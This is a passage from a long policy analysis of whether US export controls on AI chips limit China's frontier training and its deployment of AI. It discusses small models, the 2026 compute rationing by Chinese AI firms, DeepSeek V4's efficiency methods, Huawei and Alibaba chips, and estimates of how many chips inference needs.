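ChinaTalk illustrates the difference with two imaginary countries, each with as much total computing power as 2 million H100s. "Nvidiana" has about 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest in a handful of data centers. "Huaweiopolis" has about 7 million, but only 50,000 are as good as Nvidiana's newest, and those are scattered. ChinaTalk concludes that only Nvidiana can train the next generation of frontier models. Besides the links, it points to slower memory and to the newest chips' ability to calculate with 4-bit numbers, which doubles their speed but doesn't show up in comparisons at 8 bits.

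That conclusion is probably too strong, because a large training run on weak chips no longer looks impossible. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data center in Inner Mongolia that had reached the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s by August 2026, all of it in Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips. If the whole site worked as a single cluster at 30% of its top 16-bit speed, it could do as much computation in about eight months as Grok 4's training used. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China asks whether this is technically plausible in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, and the number of parameters alone doesn't show how much compute the training took.

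It looks slow, and the frontier has since advanced. The Horinger site has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Weak chips are a greater handicap in larger runs, while the links between chips don't matter at all for an adaptation job that fits on one chip.

### Retraining overnight

The argument for small models depends on retraining speed as well as cost. A developer who can retrain a model overnight can correct its mistakes while they still matter, and may end up with a better tool than someone who waits months for the next version of a more capable general model.

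*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a paper by Nvidia researchers, describes how this could work for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with other software. An agent calls its model many times during a task, usually with narrow requests such as "extract the invoice number". The developer records these calls, keeps those from successful tasks, and uses them to fine-tune a small model for one type of request. The small model then handles those requests, and the developer uses its calls for the next round of fine-tuning.

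They also point out that the software around an agent usually expects answers in one exact format. A small model fine-tuned only on that format is less likely to get it wrong than a general model, which can produce many formats and occasionally uses the wrong one. They estimate that serving a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper than serving one with 70 to 175 billion.

Researchers are still studying smaller models for this kind of work. *TinyLLM* (2025) evaluates models with fewer than 3 billion parameters on edge devices. It adapts them partly by training them on pairs of better and worse answers, which avoids the cost of reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts.

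In practice, a night's retraining may involve far fewer than 100 million tokens. If the insurer collects 5 million tokens of useful examples in a day, training the 8-billion-parameter model on them takes about half an hour. More chips would hardly speed up the cycle, because most of the time is spent collecting examples, checking them and testing the new version.

It is less clear how much work is of this sort. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends small models as the default for agents but reserves large ones for complex multi-step reasoning, safety-critical judgments and synthesizing long documents. An agent built this way still sends its hardest requests to a large model, so someone needs the chips to run that model.

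### The argument in its holders' hands

Hsu, a senior fellow at the conservative Hudson Institute, approaches the question through industrial competition. He expects denying China chips to work "more like a speed bump than a roadblock", because Chinese chips are increasingly suited to deployment and China can adapt its systems to them. He also thinks Beijing has good reason to prefer an adequate Chinese chip to a better American one, since Washington could cut off the supply again. He would still keep export controls but concentrate them on advanced training systems, very large computing clusters and sensitive military or intelligence uses, which makes sense only if chips still limit those activities.

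The arithmetic supports Hsu's claim about a factory running a 20-billion-parameter model on older chips. It gives less support to his claim about deployment across a whole economy, because that would require the large supply of hardware he assumes.

Chatham House reaches a similar position by arguing that small models become more valuable as more people adopt them for specific purposes, even though they are neither the largest models nor built with the best chips. It proposes adding other controls: compute thresholds for training powerful models, limits on the queries people can run, and checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud. These measures would do little about small models that people download and run on personal computers, but Chatham House's reasoning implies that such models will hold a growing share of the value.

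Gupta and Reddie, of the University of California, Berkeley, focus on weapons. They use "LLM Mirage" to mean the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the compute used to build it, so that restricting compute is enough to prevent misuse. They trace this belief to research from the late 2010s onward, which found that performance improves fairly predictably when larger models are trained with more compute and data. Ben Buchanan, a scholar of technology and security, then argued that chips gave the United States an unusual advantage because their production was concentrated and governments could control their export. In 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^26 operations for models that might threaten national security.

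Gupta and Reddie say that compute matters, and they don't dispute that it is a practical bottleneck for frontier research. But they object to using it to measure how easily someone could turn a model into a weapon. A threshold based on compute excludes a small model that recognizes warships and includes a huge model that does nothing dangerous. This is the most careful version of the argument, because it holds even if chip restrictions slow frontier development as intended.

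They propose to define weaponization by what people intend to do with a system and what it can demonstrably do. Government testers would try combinations of data, algorithms and chips on tasks such as finding targets in poor imagery. If they found that a cluster of mid-range chips was enough for a dangerous application, the Commerce Department would adjust its thresholds.

The calculations above suggest two problems with this proposal. A threshold low enough to stop people from running small models would have to cover gaming cards and the modules in ordinary robots, and testing might reveal the danger without making it easier to control through chips.

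Gupta and Reddie would not count a crop-monitoring model as a weapon if it needed substantial retraining to identify military targets. But retraining a small vision model takes little chip time. Collecting and labeling pictures of the targets takes more effort, so their exception depends on how hard it is to get the data.

### From one model to a whole country

The arithmetic so far is about one model at a time. The total compute that all copies of a model need depends on how many people use them and how much.

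Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, because there are no parameter updates to calculate. An assistant with 20 billion parameters that writes 10,000 tokens a day for one person would need 4 × 10^14 operations, or about three seconds on a chip that sustains 120 trillion per second. Serving a billion people would take nearly 40,000 chips running around the clock. If everyone had agents that used a hundred times as many tokens, nearly 4 million chips would be needed. These figures are on the low side, since demand has peaks and inference rarely uses a chip's full arithmetic speed.

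So a country where small models are widely used can still run short of accelerators if those models run in data centers. Epoch AI estimates that the leading frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Nobody knows how much of the rest went to small models, but demand outside the frontier companies is clearly large. A shortage may even increase the use of small models. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI expects everyday users to switch to smaller, cheaper models if access to the best ones becomes more expensive.

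The case is much stronger for models that run on people's own devices. Each phone or drone runs the model on its own hardware, so wider use doesn't draw on a shared stock of accelerators. But these devices still need chips. Huawei's Ascend 910B shows that a 7-nanometer process, which SMIC has mastered, is good enough for adapting small models. The processor in a high-end phone, however, usually comes from one of TSMC's newest production lines, so its owner can run a small model without a restricted accelerator and still depend on a leading-edge chip.

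## The case that chips limit deployment too

In 2026, several Chinese companies had strong models and willing customers but too few chips to serve them all. These shortages are the main evidence that export controls limit the use of AI as well as its development, though the evidence is much stronger for large models than for small ones.

### Why each request takes more computation

China's daily AI token usage rose from 100 billion at the start of 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026, according to official Chinese figures in Gordon's *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze* (2026). By June it had passed 500 trillion, according to TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). Some of the growth comes from new users, but each request has also become much bigger.

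The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China* (2026) cites Li Boxun, chief technology officer of the computing company Infinigence AI, on the growing length of AI exchanges. An early chatbot exchange ran to a few hundred Chinese characters. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, raised the typical exchange to about 10,000 tokens. In 2026 the average passed 50,000.

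Agents account for much of the latest increase. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight frontier models as agents on 500 real software problems, four times each. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code, and 3,500 times as many as a single reasoning question. Most were tokens the model read rather than wrote. A model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent's software resends the whole task history at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the history reaches 200,000 tokens after 100 steps, but by then the model has read about 10 million.

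Providers can store the results of processing earlier tokens, so a repeated token takes less computation than a new one, and token counts overstate the growth in computation. The Decoder also warns that these counts measure computing effort more than practical value. Some of that effort is wasted. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy tended to peak at a moderate number of tokens, and that the most expensive runs kept reopening and re-editing the same files.

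### Training that runs on inference

Inference has also become a large part of training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a checker scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Then the adjusted model starts on a new batch. With 500 problems per batch and 16 attempts at each, the model writes 8,000 answers, often thousands of tokens long, before each round of adjustment.

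Researchers call these attempts rollouts. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cite earlier measurements in which rollouts took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time in each training step. In their own tests, rollouts took 49%, or 58% when the answers were longer. Rollouts also take much of the training time for small models, and *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports 58–71% for a model with 7 billion parameters.

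Part of that time is spent waiting. In one *EfficientRollout* measurement, 99% of the answers were ready within 30 seconds, but the last took about 88 seconds, and the training step could not continue without it. Better scheduling could recover some of this time without new chips.

The key question for export controls is which property of a chip limits speed. *SortedRL* (2026) finds that memory bandwidth is the main limit on training rollouts, as it is when a model generates answers for users. A chip with fast memory but slow arithmetic can therefore help train a frontier model, even if it is poor at the rest of the training.

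*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that export controls are based on the assumption that capabilities come mainly from scaling up pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Reasoning models weaken that assumption because they also gain ability from inference.

### The argument for banning the H20

In 2025, Somala made a similar argument in the newsletter ChinaTalk about the H20, a chip Nvidia could still sell to China without a license at the time. He divided AI competition into innovation (developing new capabilities) and diffusion (using them at scale). The US government had aimed its controls at innovation by making training harder. But Somala argued that reasoning models, agents and automated AI research all benefit from more inference, so a country with plenty of inference chips could advance in both.

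His technical argument is about memory. A language model stores a record of the conversation, called the key-value cache, and reads all of it each time it writes a token. Serving many people at once makes inference cheap because the chip reads the parameters once for all of them, but each cache grows with its conversation and takes up memory that the chip could use to serve other people. Somala estimates that chips therefore use about 10% of their arithmetic speed while generating tokens, compared with 30–50% in training.

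The H20 is slower at arithmetic than the H100, but the extra speed would often go unused. According to Somala, the H20 can generate up to 20% more tokens per second than the H100, and the delay between tokens is 25% shorter when it serves few users at once. He cites an estimate that Nvidia made over a million H20s in 2024, most of them probably for China. He wanted a quick ban because chips stay useful for inference long after they are obsolete for training, so each H20 already sold would keep serving users for years.

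One part of his argument has held up poorly. Somala expected China to have ample inference capacity from its older Nvidia chips, its own accelerators, and the scattered data centers that companies had filled during the 2023 rush to build models and then left underused. He calculated that even with a fifteenth of the hardware, China could run twice as much inference as the United States if it were 30 times as efficient. The calculation relied on DeepSeek's R1 being 27 times cheaper to run than OpenAI's o1. But 27 is the ratio of the two companies' prices, $2.19 and $60 per million output tokens, which include profit margins. DeepSeek had also published its methods, so American companies could copy them.

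Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, describes a shortage of advanced computing in July 2026 while lower- and mid-tier capacity was underused. She blames incompatible software, bad scheduling and poor coordination between supply and demand. If anything, this strengthens the case for the ban Somala wanted. A good inference chip was worth more to China than he thought, because weaker chips did not make up for the shortage.

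### The rationing of early 2026

Zhipu, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, was one of the first to turn customers away. In January 2026, a new model brought so many users to its coding assistant that Zhipu cut daily new subscriptions to 20% of their previous number, according to Bloomberg's *China AI firm Zhipu limits coding agent access as demand soars*. Li and Cash (2026) reported in *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises* that the company raised the price for new subscribers by at least 30% in February.

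Zhipu released a stronger model, GLM-5, the same day, and traffic exceeded its capacity within hours. CnTechPost's *Zhipu launches global 'computing power partner' recruitment to address surging GLM-5 demand* (2026) describes queues and stuttering responses that persisted even though the company had expanded its clusters of domestic chips several times. Zhipu appealed for outside suppliers of computing power, and in April it refunded coding customers. Liu and Osawa, in *China's AI Lab Zhipu Weighs Custom Chip*, report that Zhipu has since considered designing its own chip.

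By April the shortage had reached much larger companies. Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud stopped selling its basic coding package and kept only a premium one, which often sold out. Tencent and Baidu imposed periodic quotas on heavy use of their cloud services. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, repeatedly restricted access, and its service for software developers was overloaded or suspended. ByteDance switched off a phone feature of its Doubao assistant over the Spring Festival holiday to save chips. DeepSeek's outage of nearly 12 hours in late March is weaker evidence, because services fail for many reasons.

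Prices rose as well. Yicai Global's *Alibaba Cloud Hikes AI Computing, Storage Prices by Up to 34%* attributes the increase partly to a surge in token use, and Caixin's *Business Brief (April 17)* (2026) reports three such announcements from Alibaba Cloud in four days. These companies were competing hard for market share and had a strong reason to keep prices low, so the increases suggest that they had run out of capacity.

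The problem returned with each popular release. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July and suspended new subscriptions within days. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) also reports that many users found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models.

Still, if the two national figures measure the same thing, China's token use more than tripled between March and June, while companies were rationing tokens. The shortage of chips slowed the growth of deployment but came far from stopping it.

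### One shortage in two places

A company that serves more users from the same stock of chips has fewer left for research. Justin Lin (Lin Junyang), who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models at the time, described this problem at a summit in Beijing on January 10, 2026. He said that "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute", according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, while OpenAI and others put a huge amount of their compute into next-generation research. He thought American compute might be 10 to 100 times China's.

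Lin gave no breakdown of Alibaba's chips, and translations differ in how strongly they state his claim. The version in Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026) has "most of our resources". He may also have had a motive to exaggerate. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) cites an analyst who suspected that the speakers wanted to persuade Beijing to let them buy Nvidia chips. But the rationing over the next three months fits what he said. So does a remark by Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie, reported in eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026), that he hoped the constant pressure to deliver products would ease so that young researchers could attempt breakthroughs.

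Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 80,000 to serve customers, leaving 20,000 for research. If demand rises by 10%, serving takes 88,000 chips and research drops to 12,000, a loss of 40%. Before that rise, a rival with a million chips and the same number of users would have 920,000 left for research, 46 times as many, although its total is only ten times as large. American companies may well have more users to serve, so the real difference is probably smaller. But a heavy load of customers still widens the gap in chips available for research, the use that matters most for the frontier.

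When chips are short, companies mostly cut back on experiments. Epoch AI notes that a company at the frontier has many plausible directions to test, and that OpenAI spends about ten times as much on compute as either of the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax. A company that follows others can skip many of those tests, so it may keep releasing good models for some time while it has too few chips to discover anything new. The harm from the shortage won't show up in its benchmark scores during that time.

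Companies don't always give customers first claim on computing. Alibaba's Qwen unit rationed computing internally over the Spring Festival to prioritize model training, according to Caixin. Within a few weeks of that, Alibaba Cloud was doing the opposite, shifting its limited capacity toward selling tokens.

In mid-November, DeepSeek began limiting how long free users could chat each day and how much text they could enter, citing insufficient computing power in its notices. An industry insider quoted in Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* said the company might have to choose between training, its paid service for developers and free chat. Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026) observed that Chinese labs were also updating their models more slowly, whereas in August TechNode had reported that update cycles had shortened from about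 three months to between four and six weeks. A chip shortage can cause both usage limits and model delays, so an analyst who looks at only one of these effects will underestimate the shortage.

Chinese accelerators would ease the limit on deployment if they could handle inference, and Tencent has said they are good enough for it. But Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking thousands of them into one system, and Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, consider this a viable way to speed up training but a much less effective way to lower the cost of each token.

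### Ten million users

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the size of the model. Suppose 10 million people each use a million tokens a day, equal to 20 of the 50,000-token exchanges Li describes. Together they use 10 trillion tokens a day, which is a realistic load for a popular model. According to Yicai Global, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash handled 59.2 trillion tokens in one week of November on the marketplace OpenRouter alone, or 8.5 trillion a day.

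DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token. At two operations per active parameter, a service processing 10 trillion tokens a day needs 7.4 × 10^23 operations a day, or 8.6 × 10^18 per second. If each chip performs 200 trillion useful operations per second, the service needs about 43,000 chips. With a model that has 3 billion active parameters, it would need about 3,500.

| Active parameters | Tokens per day | Chips at 200 trillion useful operations per second | Chips at 100 trillion |
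|---|---|---|---|
| 37 billion | 10 trillion | 43,000 | 86,000 |
| 3 billion | 10 trillion | 3,500 | 6,900 |
| 37 billion | 500 trillion | 2.1 million | 4.3 million |
| 3 billion | 500 trillion | 170,000 | 350,000 |

The rate of 200 trillion operations per second is about 20% of an H100's top 16-bit speed. Using Somala's figure of 10% instead would double the number of chips, as the last column shows. On the other hand, most of the tokens an agent processes are input, and a chip can process many input tokens at once, which uses its arithmetic units much better than generating output does. Reusing stored results also avoids some of the computation.

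The calculation also leaves out the arithmetic needed to look back over a long history, and it assumes people use the service evenly day and night. If demand at the busiest hour is twice the average, the company needs twice as many chips or its users have to wait. The totals could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. The ratio between the two models, about 12 to 1, is more reliable because most of these errors affect both.

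The larger model would need 43,000 H100s and occupy about half of Huawei's data center at Horinger. The smaller model needs a cluster that many companies could afford, but that cluster is still nearly five times the November 2026 rule's limit of 758 H100s for unlicensed rental to Chinese companies at one site.

### Whether the shortage reaches small models

Almost all the rationing affected large models and coding agents. Zhipu capped a coding plan, and Alibaba Cloud withdrew one. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said that agents such as OpenClaw, a popular program that carries out tasks on a user's computer, need tens or hundreds of times more tokens per task. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at 8 bits each would fill the memory of 20 H200s. Moonshot's troubles that week would not have affected someone running a small model on an office computer.

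American companies, which can buy any chip they like, also ration compute. On April 4, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers to its coding assistant use it through outside tools such as OpenClaw, whose wasteful handling of context had made the service unprofitable, according to Caixin. The Decoder reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said a shortage of compute had constrained the business in early 2026, and that revenue could otherwise have been higher. TSMC can't make enough advanced chips for everyone, and its next 3-nanometer factories will not start production until 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them.

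Export controls did not create the shortage by themselves, but they left Chinese companies to face it with far fewer chips. American companies are turning away business but continue to spend heavily on research, which Lin complained Alibaba could hardly do.

Companies can get more out of existing chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Agents could also waste fewer tokens. In the tests by Bai and colleagues, Moonshot's older Kimi K2 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than OpenAI's GPT-5 on the same tasks and solved fewer of them.

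Pricing can also contribute to shortages, since a free service can run short however many chips it has. DeepSeek charges nothing for its chatbot, and some users have said they would pay to escape the limits. Graylin and colleagues call China's compute scarcity "a managed condition rather than a crisis", which seems about right for companies still growing this fast.

The objection applies to small models mainly when data centers serve them on a huge scale, and even the 170,000 chips in the last row of the table would not have to be the best ones. Small models can run on the lower- and mid-tier hardware that Liang describes as underused, and the obstacles to using it are software and scheduling. Memory is a more general problem, because every server needs it and the data center boom has more than doubled the price of some memory chips.

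Small models can also run on phones instead of in data centers. Lin recalled phone makers telling his team that a model with 7 billion parameters was too big and one with 1.8 billion too small, and asking for 3 to 4 billion. Running a model on a phone works well for ordinary questions but less well for agents. A 3-billion-parameter model takes up 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, and a good phone can read about 80 gigabytes per second from memory, which allows it to write around 50 tokens per second. Writing a million tokens would take over five hours. Processing input is much faster, but a person who keeps an agent busy all day would probably still want a data center to run it.

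## The case that chips are not the main limit on either

Chinese developers have kept releasing strong models since the export controls began, although they have fewer and mostly weaker chips than American companies. Some analysts conclude that better methods and Chinese-made chips are also weakening the limit on frontier development. Others think the main limit is electricity or, for weapons, military institutions. There is good evidence that better methods save a great deal of compute. Chinese-made chips have a solid record in inference but a much more limited one in frontier training.

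### Hunyuan-Large, V3 and R1

In November 2024, Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight language model with 389 billion parameters. According to the model's documentation, Tencent trained it on H20s, the slowed-down chips that Nvidia made for China. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) presents this as evidence that better software could defeat hardware controls.

They also checked what the training code alone could confirm. The code uses a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, a 16-bit number format that Nvidia first supported in its 2020 generation, and a data-transfer feature that Nvidia reserves for data center chips. These requirements rule out gaming cards and older hardware, but an A100 or H100 would meet them as well as an H20, so the claim about the H20 depends on Tencent's own statement. Tencent reported using A100s for an image model the same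 year, so it doesn't seem to have been hiding its better chips.

Gupta and colleagues estimate the H20's performance at three-quarters of the H100's. That is far too high for training, because the H20 has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. Training Tencent's Hunyuan-Large took roughly 2.2 × 10^24 operations, which would take 85 days on 5,000 H20s and 13 days on 5,000 H100s if the chips ran at 40% of their top speed. Slow chips did not stop Tencent from training a good model, but a company that needs 85 days per attempt can make only four attempts a year.

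DeepSeek's V3 followed in December 2024. In DeepSeek's own tests, it matched or beat Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model on most subjects with less than a tenth of the training compute. The table's training compute estimates are based on six operations per token for each parameter in use.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
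| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Hunyuan-Large | 2024 | 389 billion | 52 billion | 7 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

A month after V3, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model made by training V3 with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek later said this training took about 147,000 chip-hours, a twentieth of what V3 had taken. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, describes R1 as close to OpenAI's o1 and credits efficient algorithms on "less sophisticated" H800 chips. But an H800 calculates as fast as an H100, and only its links to other chips are slower. V3 and R1 are therefore good evidence that skilled engineers can work around slow links. Hunyuan-Large is a better example of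 working around slow arithmetic, for which V3 and R1 are poor evidence.

### How developers save compute

An ordinary language model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its layers into many small blocks, called experts, and a routing component picks a few of them for each token. In a typical layer, V3 picks eight of 256 experts for each token and also uses one more that processes every token. It therefore needs about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary 37-billion-parameter model but performs far better.

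Developers also train models with shorter numbers. Gupta and colleagues cite tests in which training with a mix of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers ran up to 2.5 times as fast as training with 32-bit numbers alone. DeepSeek did most of the multiplication for V3 at 8 bits, which doubles an H800's top speed and halves the data it has to move compared with 16 bits. Small rounding errors can build up over trillions of operations, so DeepSeek added up the results at higher precision. In its trials, the model's error stayed within 0.25% of the error after 16-bit training. This method needs chips that support 8-bit training arithmetic, as Huawei's Ascend 950 does but its 910 series does not.

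Mixture-of-experts models create a new problem, because the experts sit on different chips and each token has to be sent to the right ones. On the H800, DeepSeek set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing cores just to move data. For V4, it split the experts into small groups so that the chips can calculate for one group while the next group's tokens are in transit. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives a rule for when this hides the delay completely. Sending a token to an expert and back moves 3*h* bytes, where *h* is the length of the list of numbers that represents the token. The expert then does 6*hd* operations, where *d* is its width, which is 3,072 in V4-Pro. That is 2*d*, or 6,144, operations per byte, so the delay is hidden if the chip can do no more than 6,144 operations in the time it takes to move one byte.

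A link that carries one gigabyte per second can therefore keep up with about 6.1 trillion operations per second. By this rule, Huawei's Ascend 910C needs about 120 gigabytes per second, and its links carry 540. The rule covers only the traffic between experts, and connections between separate groups of chips are usually much slower than those within a group. But it suggests that developers can design a model to suit slow links. DeepSeek tried the method on both Nvidia and Huawei chips and measured speedups of 1.5 to 1.73 times in ordinary inference.

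V4 also shrinks the key-value cache, the model's record of a conversation. Some layers combine every few tokens into one entry and read only the most relevant entries. Others combine many more tokens per entry and read them all. The model keeps the latest tokens uncompressed because their detail matters most. With a million tokens of history, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and its cache is one-tenth the size, so the same memory can hold ten conversations of that length instead of one.

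### What V4 runs on and what trained it

DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro's reasoning trailed the best closed models by three to six months. Its pretraining used about 2% as much compute as xAI's Grok 4, released the previous year. The 2% excludes V4's reinforcement learning and all the experiments behind it, and DeepSeek ran many of the comparisons itself. Even so, DeepSeek's success in coming this close with so little compute is the best evidence for the view that chips matter less than they seem to.

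V4 almost certainly runs well on Chinese chips. Kumar and Sahu, in *From Chips to LLMs*, report that DeepSeek and Huawei's engineers worked together on inference before the launch, and that eight Chinese chipmakers, including Cambricon, had the model running on their hardware on launch day. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek released the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips in December. Anyone with an Ascend chip can now test how well it works.

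It is much less clear which chips trained V4. Kumar and Sahu cite several sources that suggest a mix of Nvidia H800s and Huawei Ascend 910Cs. By arithmetic alone, Chinese chips could have done it, since 10,000 910Cs at 30% of their top speed would finish V4-Pro's pretraining in about 50 days.

A forensic test suggests that recent Chinese models were trained on American chips. Training starts with random numbers that depend partly on the type of chip that generates them, and traces of these numbers can be found in published models. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reports that six Chinese models released since April 2026, including V4-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3, matched Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Earlier models from the same companies matched the older Hopper generation. For V4-Flash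 and K3, the researchers reproduced the match on real Blackwell chips.

This does not prove that V4 was trained on Blackwell chips, because a company could create the starting values on one machine and train on others. It also does not prove smuggling, since renting Blackwell chips abroad was legal until November 2026. But if the inference is right, V4 is an example of doing more with good American chips and provides little evidence about whether Chinese chips can replace them in training.

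DeepSeek may try to train its next model on Huawei's chips. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, describes the plan as a step from inference to full training. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the plan to unnamed industry sources cited by a Chinese financial newspaper. As of September, no developer had confirmed training a model with more than 2 trillion parameters on Chinese chips, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026).

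Huawei's chips have handled a smaller training job on V4. James (2026) reports in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* that 1,000 Ascend 910Cs adjusted every parameter during post-training, the stage after pretraining. The claim comes from the Shenzhen city government, but it is plausible because the chips have enough memory. The job needs about 26 terabytes at 16 bytes per parameter, and 1,000 of these chips have 128 terabytes. If the team used 10 billion tokens, the computation would have taken only about four hours. A cluster of this size can adapt one of the largest open-weight models but would need well over a year to pretrain it.

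### Zhipu's looped model

On November 23, 2026, Zhipu (Z.ai) announced GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company claims the model performs like models with 2 to 3 trillion. *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) explains that the model passes each token through 28 of its 78 layers a second time. This gives each token more computation without adding parameters.

Zhipu published controlled tests only for a model with 30 billion parameters. The looped version beat the ordinary one on all five benchmarks. For example, it scored 30% rather than 19% on a mathematics competition, and 56% rather than 48% on graduate-level science questions. The looped version also used about 10% more training compute, which may explain some of the gain. For GLM-5.4, Zhipu has published only a chart in which the model beats its predecessor in 51% of comparisons and loses in 23%, with no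 details of the tasks or the judging. So far, only the company's own statement supports the comparison with models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

If the claim holds up, the saving is mainly in memory. At 8 bits per parameter, GLM-5.4 takes up 750 gigabytes, while a model with 2 to 3 trillion parameters takes up 2,000 to 3,000. But the loop adds 28 layers of computation to the original 78, which increases the arithmetic per token by about 36%. Using more arithmetic to save memory makes sense for a Chinese company in 2026, when high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's output. Some of the benefit may be lost because the model's reasoning tends to run too long. In early outside coding tests that Maier cites, it took about four times as long as a competitor at its highest effort setting.

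### Alibaba's chips

Alibaba says it is already training its next Qwen model on chips from T-Head, its chip unit. Chief executive Eddie Wu told investors in November that he expected these chips to fully support training ultra-large models by the first quarter of 2027, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power*.

Wu's prepared remarks, in 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会* (2026), give a slightly slower timetable. T-Head will start mass production of its V900 chip that quarter, and V900 clusters will reach large-scale commercial use in the second quarter. Wu said the V900 would have three times the computing power of the current M890 and handle both training and inference for very large models.

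All of this evidence comes from company statements. An executive on an earnings call has legal reasons not to invent a training run, so some training on T-Head chips is probably under way. But Wu did not say how many T-Head chips the run uses or whether it also uses other chips. He also predicted that demand for compute would exceed supply worldwide for several more years, which does not fit well with the idea that chips are no longer the main limit.

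### Whether the controls build up China's chip industry

Others accept that the controls hurt at first but argue that they create the competitor they were supposed to hold back. Jensen Huang made this case in Taipei in May 2025, calling the controls a failure and saying they had given Chinese companies the energy and government support to move faster. He has a strong interest in the argument because the controls cost Nvidia billions of dollars in sales, but people without that interest have made it too.

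Export controls have helped Chinese chipmakers mainly by bringing them customers. Beijing had spent heavily on its chip industry since 2014, but Chinese companies kept buying foreign chips because they were better. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell argue in CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* that the risk of losing foreign supplies got these companies to buy Chinese chips, which years of government pressure had failed to do. Chinese chipmakers gained revenue and advice on what to fix from buyers who had to make the chips work. Chinese toolmakers' share of the country's chip equipment market rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. Kumar and Sahu put China's self-sufficiency in AI chips at 41% in 2025, up from less than 10% in 2020.

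These shares exaggerate the progress. If Chinese firms keep selling 500,000 chips a year in China while Nvidia's sales there fall from a million to 500,000, the domestic share rises from a third to half. Some of Huawei's supply was also not domestic, since it used shell companies to get an estimated 2 million or more logic dies from TSMC, according to Blablová and Rahman. CSIS notes that the gains in equipment probably came mostly from older kinds of chips.

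It is also hard to know what Beijing would have done without the controls. It already aimed to supply 70% of the country's chips domestically by 2025, but reached only about 30%. In late 2026, it withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report cited by Kok and colleagues. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, told The Cipher Brief that keeping China dependent on Western technology indefinitely was never realistic, and that the controls buy time.

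The controls probably did speed up China's chip industry, but this argument fits poorly with the claim that chips are not the main limit. If developers could get by on clever methods alone, companies would not rewrite their software for worse chips, and the Chinese government would not spend so much on chipmaking.

### What Chinese factories can supply

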